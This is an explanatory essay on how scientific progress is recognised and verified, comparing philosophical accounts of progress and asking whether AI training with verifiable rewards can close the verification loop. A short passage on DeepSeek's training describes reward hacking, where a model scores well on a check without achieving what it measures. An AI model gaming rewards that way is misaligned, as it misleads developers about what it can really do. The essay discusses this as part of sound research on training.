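# How scientific progress is recognised and verified, and whether AI systems can close the verification loop

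## What has to be judged when a discovery is claimed

Scientific progress is the improvement of scientific knowledge over time. Philosophers of science study both what that improvement consists in and how to recognise it. Ilkka Niiniluoto, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002, revised 2024), calls the first a conceptual question and the second a question of method.

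The question of method now has a practical side, because AI developers train models by scoring their output automatically. In April 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, how people recognise scientific progress and whether developers could train an AI system on that recognition. Patel also suggested that if no automatic test of scientific ideas is possible, developers might instead build scientists' taste in theories directly into models, provided that taste has been consistent across periods and fields.

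Patel came to the question through history. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves round the Sun. Critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift as the Earth travels. Nobody measured that shift until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves. In a follow-up essay, Patel argues that such delays make big conceptual breakthroughs hard to turn into a training signal.

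### Correct, new, and an advance

"Recognising a discovery" can mean several things, which an invented case helps to distinguish. A fever returns every summer to a valley where doctors blame it on bad air from the marsh. A visiting physician sends the local medical society three claims: that the fever is most common in August, that 41 of her 90 patients have surnames beginning with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and that the brown mosquito carries it.

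The August claim is correct but not new, because the society printed it forty years ago. The surname claim is correct and new, but doctors can't use it. The mosquito claim is new but strictly speaking false, because people find out much later that a grey mosquito carries the fever and the brown one is harmless. It is still the only one of the three that advances medicine in the valley, since blaming the wrong species of insect is much closer to the truth than blaming bad air.

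Each judgement needs a different comparison. Checking whether a claim is correct means comparing it with the world or, in mathematics, checking the proof. Checking whether it is new means searching what others have published. Whether it is an advance depends on what the field knew and wanted to know at the time, so the mosquito claim would not have been an advance fifty years later. Niiniluoto writes of published work in general that an assessor has to establish what a work claims, or which problems it solves, and relate that to the state of knowledge when it appeared.

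A claimed discovery has to be judged on more than whether it is correct, even apart from the question of credit. Niiniluoto reports an argument for this from decision theory. Suppose a scientist gains one unit of value by accepting a true answer and nothing by accepting a false one. The expected value of an answer then equals its probability, so the best policy is to accept only what is certain. "Either an insect carries the fever or no insect does" would earn the full unit, because it is true whatever the facts are. Rewarding only boldness also fails. If less probable answers earn more, a contradiction earns the most, because its probability is zero. Truth needs to be combined with something else, and the rival definitions of progress disagree about what that is, or whether truth belongs in the definition at all.

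Recognition is a scientific community's judgement that a result is an advance, and communities sometimes get this wrong. A heavily cited paper has certainly influenced its field, but Niiniluoto points out that it may have moved the field in the wrong direction. The quality of the work doesn't show whether a result is an advance either, because skilled projects sometimes find nothing important and less competent ones sometimes get lucky.

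### The verification loop

In the verification loop, a scientist makes a claim, tests it, and uses the result to correct the next claim. A verifier is any person, procedure or program that accepts or rejects a claim within the loop, such as a journal referee or a program that compares an exam answer with the answer key. Some loops are much more useful than others, and four properties account for most of the difference.

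There can be a long delay between making a claim and learning whether it is true. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

The cost of a test has to be judged separately from its speed, because the slower test isn't always the more expensive one. Nielsen mentions that researchers spent several billion dollars over several decades to work out roughly 180,000 protein structures by experiment. That comes to more than ten thousand dollars for each structure that someone might check a prediction against.

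A verifier can err by accepting false claims or by rejecting true ones, so its accuracy has to be described with two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of true claims it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of false claims it accepts. A verifier that accepts everything has a perfect true-positive rate but is useless because it also accepts every false claim.

The last property is coverage, which is how much of the claim the test touches. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes the problem for software. Programmers usually check a program by running it on a set of test inputs, which covers only a fraction of the inputs it could receive. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a thousand tests leave nearly all of them unchecked. The resulting mistakes could be counted in the false-positive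 rate, but they need a different remedy from those caused by noise. Repeating a noisy measurement averages the noise away, whereas rerunning the same thousand tests adds nothing about the other inputs. Similarly, repeating a drug trial on young men doesn't show how the drug affects women or older men.

### Real progress and estimated progress

Niiniluoto calls a goal "effectively recognizable" if a routine or mechanical test can show that someone has reached it or come closer to it. Completing a sudoku is such a goal, but finding the cause of a fever is not, because nobody has the answer to compare with. For goals that lack such a test, he separates real progress, a step that brings a theory closer to the truth, from estimated progress, a step that seems to do so on the evidence at hand. The two can differ for a long time. His examples are Aristarchus and Alfred Wegener, who proposed that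 continents drift. Both were close to the truth while the evidence still made their theories look poor.

The fever example illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a theory scores 1 if it is exactly right, 0.8 if a mosquito is the carrier but the theory names the wrong one, and 0 if it is wholly wrong. On their evidence, the valley's doctors give marsh air a probability of 70%, the grey mosquito 20% and the brown mosquito 10%. A theory's estimated score is the average of its scores in these three cases, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.26 for "the brown mosquito carries it" and 0.70 for "marsh air causes it". Switching from marsh air to the brown mosquito therefore lowers the estimated score, but it raises the true score from 0 to 0.8 because the grey mosquito is the actual carrier.

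For the estimate to catch up, the probabilities have to move, and Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should move them. In words: a hypothesis gains probability when the evidence was more to be expected if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and where it ends up depends also on how probable it was beforehand. Writing *h* for the hypothesis, *e* for the evidence and P(*h* | *e*) for the probability of *h* given *e*, the rule is

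$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e \mid h)\,P(h) + P(e \mid \text{not } h)\,P(\text{not } h)}$$

Suppose that families who sleep under nets catch less fever. The doctors put the probability of seeing this at 70% if either mosquito carries the fever, and at 10% if the air is the cause, since it could happen by chance. In a hundred valleys like this one, a mosquito would carry the fever in 30, and 21 of those would show the effect of the nets. The air would be the cause in the other 70, and 7 of those would show it anyway. A mosquito is therefore the carrier in 21 of the 28 valleys that show the effect, so the probability of a mosquito rises from 30% to 75%. Nets keep out both species equally well, so the grey one remains twice as likely as the brown one, at 50% against 25%. The physician's claim has not changed, but the brown-mosquito theory now has an estimated score of 0.25 + 0.5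 × 0.8 = 0.65, against 0.25 for marsh air.

Niiniluoto concedes that estimates of this kind can go wrong because the evidence may mislead, as may the probabilities that people bring to it. The philosopher Larry Laudan wanted to avoid this difficulty. He required every rational goal of science to be effectively recognizable, and he ruled out truth because it fails that requirement. Niiniluoto finds this too strict because he thinks reasonable indicators of progress are enough to make a goal worth pursuing. Nielsen seems to agree with Niiniluoto. When Patel spoke of a "process" by which science sorts better theories from worse, Nielsen objected that the word suggests something set in advance, and that scientists share no standard procedure for this.

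A developer who wants an automatic training signal is more constrained than either philosopher, because she can only use a test that a program can run. Even if she agrees with Niiniluoto about the aims of science, in practice she has to meet Laudan's requirement or settle for training the model on an indicator.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a procedure scores it, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce worked examples, often written by people. Reinforcement learning can work without such examples, as long as there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

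Developers of chat assistants have often scored answers with a reward model, a second model fitted to people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, replaced the reward model with a simple check and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An answer that passed the check earned 10 points, and any other answer earned none. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions that a program could check were followed. Early gains were modest, with the smallest model improving from 84.3% to 87.6% on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

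*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went much further with the same idea. Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, a fixed rule marked them, and each answer received credit relative to the rest of its group:

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving aside a second reward, for layout). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the characteristic difficulty of RLVR is that successes may be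 rare, although the signal is often less noisy than human preference. R1-Zero evidently produced enough right answers to learn from. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, although the accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, not on the reasoning.

In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training. Mathematics and coding suit it because a program can compare a number with an answer key, or run code against tests, often within seconds and on many attempts at once. Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that, in practice, the model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Wei adds that people can create such conditions by doing work in advance. Once someone has written an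 answer key or a good set of tests, each check takes very little effort.

These conditions sometimes fail even for tasks done on a computer. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long, and its model improved little on them. For writing, its researchers found it hard to construct a dependable reward at all. Reward models did not solve the problem because they are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, meaning that the model being trained scores well on the check without achieving what the check was meant to measure.

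A fixed check can itself fail, either because a model finds wrong answers that pass or because the check rejects correct ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) understates the problem by counting only the first as a way for RLVR to fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may also solve a problem correctly and lose the reward because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format.

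All these rewards concern correctness. An answer key exists because somebody has already solved the problem, so the reward cannot depend on whether the answer is new. Nor does passing a set of tests make a program worth having. Nielsen sees something similar among programmers he knows. They can now build a prototype in three hours instead of three weeks, but they run short of good design ideas, and he says there isn't really a verification loop for those.

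### The order of the work

Someone judging a claimed discovery does best to choose a standard of progress first, because without one it is unclear what "better" means. She can then assess the evidence. If a prediction has failed, she has to decide which of its underlying assumptions to give up. If rival theories fit the same observations, she may have to choose between them before a decisive test exists. She also needs to check the experimental claims that these judgements depend on.

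A developer building feedback for an AI system faces these problems too, and must also calculate how reliable a verifier has to be when most of the claims it receives are false. The answer affects every kind of feedback. Formal proof and running code come first below because their feedback loops are the shortest, followed by laboratory experiment and then, where no test exists, the judgement of experts or other models. The hardest case is whether an AI system can find a new theory and recognise it as better. That question draws on all of these kinds of feedback, as does any estimate of how far developers can close the loop.

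## Choosing a standard of progress

In the early nineteenth century John Dalton proposed that matter consists of indivisible atoms. About a hundred years later J. J. Thomson concluded from experiments with cathode rays that atoms contain smaller particles, called electrons, spread through a positively charged material. Ernest Rutherford then fired alpha particles at gold foil and inferred that most of an atom's mass sits in a small positive nucleus. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons circling the nucleus can have only certain fixed energies. Hardly anyone would want to reverse any of these steps. But all four theories are, strictly speaking, false, so the improvement can't have been that a true theory replaced a false one.

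Finnur Dellsén's survey *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* (2018) starts from this sequence and compares four views of what the improvement was. The theories may have come closer to the truth, solved more problems, added to what physicists knew, or increased their understanding. Dellsén points out in *Understanding scientific progress* (2021) that a research project may promise progress by one standard and none by another, so someone deciding what to fund needs to know which standard to use. He also distinguishes what constitutes progress, which is the subject of the four accounts, from what only promotes it. A better microscope, for example, promotes progress because of what people later find with it.

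### Closeness to the truth

Karl Popper held that science can progress by getting closer to the truth without ever reaching it. He tried to define this closeness, which philosophers call truthlikeness, by comparing the consequences of theories. On his definition, theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if B keeps all of A's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either adds a true one or drops a false one.

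In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller each showed that this never holds between two false theories. Suppose A and B are both false, and let *f* be a false consequence of B. If B has a true consequence *t* that A lacks, then "*f* and *t*" is a false statement that follows from B but not from A, because *t* doesn't follow from A. B therefore also has a false consequence that A lacks. Now suppose instead that A has a false consequence *g* that B lacks. The statement "either *f* is false or *g* is true" is true because *f* is false, and it follows from A because *g* does. It can't follow from B, because B implies *f*, and the two together would imply *g*. B therefore lacks a true consequence that A has. Either kind of improvement brings a loss that disqualifies it, so Popper's definition can't rank Rutherford's theory above Thomson's.

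Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie started again from similarity. They list every complete possibility *C*ᵢ that a given language can describe. Exactly one of these, *C*\*, is the whole truth in that language. A theory *T* leaves some of the possibilities open and excludes the rest, and Tr(*T*, *C*\*) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the open ones match *C*\*. Replacing *T* with *T*′ is then progress exactly when

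$$Tr(T, C^*) < Tr(T', C^*)$$

Suppose Zoe and Max are in a windowless office, guessing whether it is cold, whether it is raining and whether it is windy outside. There are eight possible combinations, and the truth is that it is cold, rainy and windy. Each guess is scored by the share of the three facts it gets right. Zoe guesses hot, dry and still, and scores 0. Max guesses hot, rainy and windy, and scores 2/3. Both guesses are wrong, but switching from Zoe's to Max's is progress.

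Most theories leave several possibilities open, and Oddie scores such a theory by averaging the scores of those possibilities. "It is cold" leaves open four, which score 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so it also scores 2/3. But averaging can give a less informative statement a higher score. "It is either cold, rainy and windy or the exact opposite" is true and scores 0.5. Allowing Max's guess as a third possibility tells us less about the weather but raises the average to about 0.56.

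Niiniluoto's measure avoids this by combining two distances, where the distance of a possibility from the truth is the share of the facts it gets wrong. With weights in the ratio Niiniluoto suggests for many applications, it becomes

$$Tr(T, C^*) = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}D_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{3}D_{\text{sum}}$$

Here *D*min is the distance of the closest possibility that the theory leaves open. *D*sum is the sum of the distances of all the open possibilities, divided by 4, the total for all eight. "It is cold" has a *D*min of 0 and a *D*sum of 1/3, so it scores 0.89. Max now scores 0.75 and Zoe 0.25. Weakening the either-or statement lowers its score from 0.92 to 0.89, as it should. "I don't know" scores 0.67, more than the 0.5 for a complete guess with two errors.

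Nobody in the office can see *C*\*, so they can only estimate these scores. The estimate is the same weighted average as in the fever example. For evidence *E*, the expected truthlikeness of *T* is

$$ExTr(T, E) = \sum_i Pr(C_i \mid E)\; Tr(T, C_i)$$

Suppose that, on the evidence, Zoe's guess has a probability of 40%, Max's 30% and the true description 30%. If we again score each by the share of facts it gets right, Zoe's expected score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. Max's is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3, or about 0.63, and the true description's is 0.5. Zoe's guess is the most probable of the three, but Max's has the highest expected score because it will be at least partly right in every case.

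The best argument for this standard is that it can rank false theories without assuming that anyone knows the truth. It also implies that a verifier that accepts only true claims could make a false theory worse. Niiniluoto imagines a theory that there are either 9 or 20 planets. Someone then learns, correctly, that there are either 8 or 20. Combining the two gives 20, which is further from the truth than the original theory was.

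Miller's later objection is harder to deal with. He argued that the ranking of two theories depends on the language that describes the possibilities. Imagine a country where cold days usually bring rain and wind and hot days are usually dry and still. Its people have no words for "rainy" or "windy". They say whether it is cold, whether the rainfall is normal for the temperature, and whether the wind is. They can describe exactly the same eight possibilities, but they count the errors differently:

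| | In our terms | Errors | In their terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | cold, rainy, windy | 0 | cold, normal rainfall, normal wind | 0 |
| Max | hot, rainy, windy | 1 | hot, abnormal rainfall, abnormal wind | 3 |
| Zoe | hot, dry, still | 3 | hot, normal rainfall, normal wind | 1 |

Switching from Zoe's guess to Max's is progress in one language and a step backwards in the other. In a survey, Dellsén doubts that science has a single right language that could settle the matter, and adds that if it did, we presumably couldn't tell which it was. Niiniluoto replies that we need to compare two theories only as answers to the same question, after translating them into a common framework. This seems right for a narrow question. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella wants to know about rain, and Max is right about rain in either language. For a broad theory, the difficulty becomes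 deciding which questions count and how much.

### Solving problems

Thomas Kuhn argued that such comparisons break down in a scientific revolution, because when scientists change their basic concepts, there is no neutral way to judge whether the later theory is closer to the truth. Miller's objection strengthens his case, since a revolution may change the language on which the measure depends. Kuhn proposed assessing theories by how well they solve the puzzles scientists set themselves, and Larry Laudan developed this into a full account.

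Laudan defines progress as an increase in problem-solving effectiveness. A theory earns credit for the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves. It loses credit for anomalies, which are problems that a rival theory has solved but it has not, and for conceptual problems, such as contradicting itself or another accepted theory. For example, Rutherford's theory doesn't explain why hydrogen gives off light only at certain fixed wavelengths. Bohr's theory does, because an electron that can have only certain energies can gain or lose only certain amounts. A judge can describe this progress without asking whether electrons really move as Bohr imagined, which is the main attraction of Laudan's account.

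Scoring progress by problems solved is not straightforward. Niiniluoto asks whether the orbit of Mars is one problem for Newton's mechanics or infinitely many, since the theory gives the planet's position at every moment. A new theory may also abandon problems that the old one had solved, which philosophers call Kuhn-losses. The members of a research tradition also decide what counts as a problem, so they can make progress without changing any theory, by deciding that an unsolved problem was never a genuine one. Sometimes that decision is right, but a field could apparently also raise its score by lowering its standards.

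Alexander Bird objects that Laudan's account does not require solutions to be true. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had found a theory that implied this, he and his contemporaries would have had a problem and a solution that met their own standards, so by Laudan's account they would have made progress. Bird thinks it is plainly wrong to call this progress, because the solution would only have added a second false belief to the first.

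Laudan would not have seen this as a defect. He held that truth is "closed to epistemic access", meaning that nobody can tell whether a theory is true. Scientists have believed so many false theories that he distrusted any claim that the present ones are true, or even closer to the truth than their predecessors. If progress required truth, nobody could tell whether science was progressing, so he required the goals of science to be recognisable. In *Philosophy of Progress* he describes his motive more modestly, writing that the accepted means of reaching science's traditional goals are not available to us, so he looked for other ways that are available.

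Laudan's argument is a good reason for a judge to use solved problems as a test. It is a much weaker reason to say that Oresme would have made progress, because a theory can be an improvement long before anyone can show it, as Aristarchus's was. Laudan's own standard doesn't fully meet his requirement either, because no routine test shows how important a problem is or where one problem ends and the next begins. Niiniluoto also distinguishes the problems a theory has solved so far from all those it could solve, and a judge can see only the ones already solved.

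### Accumulating knowledge

In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argues that scientific progress consists only of the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Like most philosophers, he holds that a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and she has adequate justification for believing it. Oresme's imagined solution does not count as progress on this account because it isn't true. Bird differs from Niiniluoto in requiring justification.

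Bird's main argument for this standard is about luck. The French physicist René Blondlot believed he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays, from subjective observations that were very unreliable in the circumstances. N-rays don't exist. But suppose they had existed, so that Blondlot was right by accident. Bird's intuition is that the "discovery" would still not have been progress. He says the same of a real case, Wegener's theory of continental drift. He thinks geologists would have made no progress by accepting it in 1912, because the evidence was too weak.

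Suppose the doctors in the fever valley had become convinced that the grey mosquito carries the fever because one of them had dreamt it. Their theory would be right, and they could correctly explain why people who sleep under nets stay well. By any measure of truthlikeness, this would be a large improvement on the marsh-air theory. But the doctors would be no better at choosing between theories, because they would have believed in the brown mosquito just as readily if the dream had been different, and they would have no reason to keep their theory if somebody dreamt something else.

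Darrell Rowbottom (2008) makes a similar distinction in *N-rays and the semantic view of scientific progress*, suggesting that justification may be a means to progress without being part of it. In *What scientific progress is not* (2010), he adds that even false beliefs may promote progress. Dellsén (2016), in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding*, explains Bird's intuition by comparing Blondlot with an athlete who uses drugs to cut a second off her 100-metre time. People hesitate to call this progress because they disapprove of how she did it, but she does run faster. A survey on the question by psychologically minded philosophers gives neither side much support. Dellsén cites it in 2016 as failing to support Bird's intuition, but in his later overview as some sign that many people share it.

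On balance, it seems better to count the lucky belief as progress that nobody is yet entitled to claim. The verification loop still depends on justification, because it is the only way to tell a lucky theory from an unlucky one.

Bird's account has more trouble with the atom. Nobody can know a false theory, so a series of false theories seems to add nothing to knowledge. Bird replies that each false theory implies a weaker claim that is true. If a theory is approximately right, then the claim that it is approximately right is true, and scientists can know that claim. Niiniluoto objects that scientists at the time don't know how wide the margin of error would have to be. Bird's reply also doesn't describe what scientists do. Astronomers gave up Ptolemy's theory that the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe, rather than keeping an approximate version of it.

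The history of genetics provides another objection to Bird's account. Charles Darwin in 1868, Francis Galton in 1879 and August Weismann in 1892 each proposed a different carrier of inherited traits, and all three are now considered fundamentally mistaken. Between 1902 and 1904, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri correctly proposed chromosomes. Dellsén (2021) argues that the earlier failures gave biologists in 1905 good reason to distrust the chromosome theory, whatever the direct evidence for it. They therefore didn't know that it was true, and on Bird's account they hadn't yet made progress. This argument depends on how much three failures should count against a fourth attempt. Bird could answer that the evidence from Boveri's work on sea urchins and Sutton's on grasshoppers was strong enough to outweigh them. Still, it would be strange if the importance of the chromosome theory in 1905 depended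 on how many people had already got the answer wrong.

### Increasing understanding

Dellsén holds that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. Someone grasps an explanation, in his sense, if they can say what would happen if circumstances were somewhat different, which a person who has only memorised it can't do. Being able to predict something without explaining it counts as partial understanding. For example, a person who can forecast the weather from a range of barometer readings understands something about the weather, even if she can't say why the barometer works.

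This standard requires neither justification nor belief. Dellsén's main example is Albert Einstein's 1905 paper on particles suspended in a liquid. Einstein assumed that heat is the motion of molecules, a theory many physicists still rejected, and calculated that molecular collisions would make the particles jiggle visibly under a microscope. Microscopists had reported a jiggling known as Brownian motion, but Einstein wrote that his information about it was too imprecise for him to judge whether it was the movement he had derived. On Dellsén's reading, Einstein knew neither that the theory was true nor that the phenomenon was real. He still explained a real phenomenon correctly, and few would deny that this was progress.

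A defender of Bird can point out that Einstein did come to know that *if* the molecular theory is true, suspended particles will move in this way. Dellsén answers with Bird's own example. Oresme, with a theory from which the splitting of diamonds followed, would have had the same kind of conditional knowledge. The defender must therefore either credit Oresme with progress or deny that Einstein made any. The argument is strong, and it suggests that explanation can grow without new justified belief in either the theory or the thing explained. But Einstein's case differs from Oresme's because the molecules and movements were real, which his 1905 paper could not establish by itself.

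Knowledge can also grow without understanding. Dellsén mentions a correlation between births outside Berlin's hospitals and the number of storks around the city, and a 0.99 correlation between American margarine consumption and divorces in Maine from 2000 to 2009. Both are true and well documented, but they are coincidences and don't help anyone explain or predict anything. Bird has to count them as progress, if only a little. A machine-written proof that few people understand might likewise add to knowledge while adding little to understanding.

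In his 2021 version, Dellsén describes understanding as having an accurate and comprehensive model of what a phenomenon depends on. Progress occurs when research makes public the information people need for such a model. This is close to the truthlikeness account, but he describes two differences. The first is application. Suppose a spring of stiffness *k* pulls on an object of mass *m*, at a distance *x* from its resting point. Two established laws give the force as *kx* and the acceleration as force divided by mass, so the object accelerates at *kx*/*m*. This result follows logically from what physicists already accepted, so it can't make their theories more truthlike. Yet it shows that the acceleration depends on the mass and not on the volume. Niiniluoto replies to arguments of this kind that real scientists don't know everything that follows from their theories, so working out a consequence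 answers a question that was still open to them.

The other difference concerns useful falsehoods. Physicists usually derive Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, by assuming that its molecules never collide. The molecules do collide, and physicists can derive the law without assuming otherwise. Dellsén thinks they keep the assumption because it vividly conveys that collisions make no difference to the law.

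Dellsén's standard may exclude too much. Bird objects that the discovery of X-rays in 1895 was progress even though it didn't reveal what anything depends on, and that astronomers make progress when they catalogue stars. Dellsén responds to the similar case of raw data by saying that collecting it often promotes progress without constituting it, though he wouldn't much mind widening the definition to include it. This answer is reasonable for star catalogues but less convincing for X-rays, since most people would call the discovery itself an advance, and would have done so before anyone had explained the rays.

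### The atom by each standard

Applied to the atom, the four accounts agree more often than their defenders' arguments would suggest:

| Step | Closer to the truth? | Better at solving problems? | More knowledge? | More understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalton to Thomson | Yes: atoms do contain electrons | Yes: Thomson could account for cathode rays | Yes: atoms have negatively charged parts | Yes: electrons explain the rays |
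| Thomson to Rutherford | Yes: the mass is in a nucleus | Mixed: explains why some alpha particles bounce back, but not why atoms are stable | Yes: most of the mass is in a small core | Yes: the nucleus explains the bouncing |
| Rutherford to Bohr | Probably: right about hydrogen's energies, wrong about orbits | Probably: explains hydrogen's wavelengths, but conflicts with accepted electrical theory | Only if the evidence for fixed energies was already good enough | Yes for prediction, doubtful for explanation |

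The first column compares each theory with modern quantum theory, as a stand-in for the whole truth. Niiniluoto allows this for judging past theories, but it wasn't possible in 1913. Even with hindsight, judging the last step, from Rutherford to Bohr, means weighing a success against an error. Bohr got hydrogen's main energy levels almost exactly right, but he gave its electron one unit of angular momentum in the lowest state, where modern theory gives it none. Rutherford didn't make that mistake because he hadn't specified a value.

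Laudan's standard gives the least settled result for Rutherford. According to the electrical theory of the day, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and fall in almost at once. That is a serious conceptual problem, and whether it outweighs the solved problem of the alpha particles depends on how important each is. Bohr then simply declared that electrons in the permitted orbits don't radiate, which removed the collapse but contradicted the electrical theory.

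Every entry in the knowledge column is a true statement picked out of a false theory. These statements are easy to pick out with hindsight, but a physicist in 1913 might just as well have chosen to keep Bohr's orbits.

Bohr's last entry is doubtful because Dellsén accepts an explanation that contains falsehoods only if they make no difference to what is being explained. Leaving collisions out of Boyle's law meets that condition, but Bohr's orbits don't obviously meet it, because he used them to derive the energies.

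### What a judge could check at the time

A judge in 1913 would have looked for something different under each standard. To apply the truthlikeness standard directly, she would have needed to know the whole truth about the atom. Without it, she could only have estimated truthlikeness by deciding how probable each possibility was and how much each kind of error mattered. Two careful judges could have disagreed about both.

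With Laudan's standard, she would have had much more evidence to use. Spectroscopists had already measured hydrogen's wavelengths, so she could have compared their figures with Bohr's, and she could have seen that his theory conflicted with accepted physics. She would still have had to decide how much weight to give that conflict.

A contemporary who wanted to know whether Bohr had added to knowledge could assess his evidence, but couldn't separately check that his conclusion was true. Bird's standard requires both justification and truth, but only justification can be assessed at the time, and Bird's critics think justification is inessential to progress.

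Some parts of understanding are easier to check than others. A judge can test whether someone grasps a theory by asking him to predict what would happen in a case he hasn't seen. If the experiment is feasible, she can find out whether his prediction is right. She can't check as directly whether his explanation is correct, just as Einstein's readers couldn't in 1905.

A judge's aim can differ from her test. It seems most sensible to aim at theories that are closer to the truth, or that give a better understanding, and to use solved problems and successful predictions as indicators in Niiniluoto's sense. Where rivals do about equally well on these, she will need further criteria, such as the simplicity and scope that Kuhn listed. She can also make Laudan's test stricter, without knowing which theories are true, by requiring someone to reproduce a phenomenon before anyone gets credit for explaining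 it. For example, Oresme's contemporaries could have checked the supposed effect of hot goat's blood on diamonds before trying to explain it.

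## Deciding what a failed prediction refutes

If a successful prediction counts in a theory's favour, a failed one ought to count against it. Karl Popper went further and held that only the failures can be conclusive. However many white swans people have seen, the next one may be black, but a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. He concluded that scientists can falsify a general theory although they can never verify it, and that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. With *T* for the theory and *E* for the observation it predicts, a falsification has this form:

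$$T \Rightarrow E, \quad \text{not } E \quad \therefore \quad \text{not } T$$

The reasoning is valid, but its first premise is rarely true. Newton's theory of gravitation doesn't say where Uranus will be tonight. To work that out, an astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the Sun and the other planets. She has to assume that nothing else is pulling on Uranus, and she has to trust her telescope. Philosophers call such background claims auxiliary assumptions. With *A* for all of them together, the argument becomes

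$$(T \text{ and } A) \Rightarrow E, \quad \text{not } E \quad \therefore \quad \text{not } (T \text{ and } A)$$

A failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the accompanying assumptions is false. The philosopher John Worrall points out that the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained this in 1906, some thirty years before Popper's work. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) quotes Duhem on the problem. The experiment shows a physicist that there is an error somewhere among the propositions she used, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". If she concludes that the theory is false, she can be only as confident in that conclusion as she is in the other propositions.

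Popper allowed scientists to save a theory after a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary assumption, as long as the change exposed the theory to new tests and didn't merely explain the failure away.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every body pulling on Uranus. He used the deviations to calculate the position of an unseen planet. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that position and found Neptune within one degree of it.

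Le Verrier's orbit for the new planet was about a fifth too large, and his estimate of its mass was about twice the true value, although popular accounts often credit him with working out both. The two errors largely cancelled out in the years that mattered, so he got the direction right while relying on some false assumptions.

Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's theory predicted. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun, and it moves 43 arcseconds a century further than the pull of the known planets can explain. At that rate, the excess would take about three million years to add up to a full circle. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed the same kind of repair as before, one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur reported seeing the supposed planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, cross the Sun, but decades of searching, some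 of it during eclipses, never confirmed it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity gives the missing 43 arcseconds without any extra planet, so this time the error was in Newton's theory.

In both cases, Le Verrier defended the same theory against the same kind of discrepancy by giving up the same assumption. Popper's rule permits both repairs because astronomers could work out from each one where to look. After the success with Neptune, Le Verrier had reasonable grounds to try again in 1859, and he could not have known from the logic alone that the second attempt would fail.

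### The Pioneer spacecraft

A more recent discrepancy led some physicists to wonder about the theory of gravity again. NASA launched Pioneer 10 and 11 in the early 1970s, and both eventually travelled beyond the planets. In *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, Anderson, Lau and colleagues reported that the frequency of the radio signals was drifting, as if something were pulling the craft towards the Sun more strongly than expected. The extra acceleration was (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻⁸ cm/s², roughly a ten-billionth of gravity at the Earth's surface.

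They wrote that one must investigate the spacecraft before blaming the theory of gravity. Each spacecraft carried a plutonium power source, and radiation pushes back slightly on whatever emits it. A craft that gives off more heat on the side facing away from the Sun is therefore pushed slightly towards the Sun. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data did not support the heat models proposed by then.

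The heat explanation could be tested further. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* pointed out that the push should fade as the plutonium decays, with a half-life of 87.74 years. The supply of heat would have fallen by about 9% over the 11.5 years of data covered by earlier analyses, and by about 21% over the 30 years of usable records, which might be enough to notice.

In *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (2012), Turyshev, Toth and colleagues then built a detailed computer model of heat flow through the spacecraft, using the design documents and the temperatures the craft had sent back. They used the model to calculate the heat's push on the craft, and separately estimated the push from the radio signals. The two estimates agreed in strength, direction and change over time, within their statistical errors, leaving no unexplained acceleration. Turyshev was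 one of the physicists who had earlier found the heat models unsupported.

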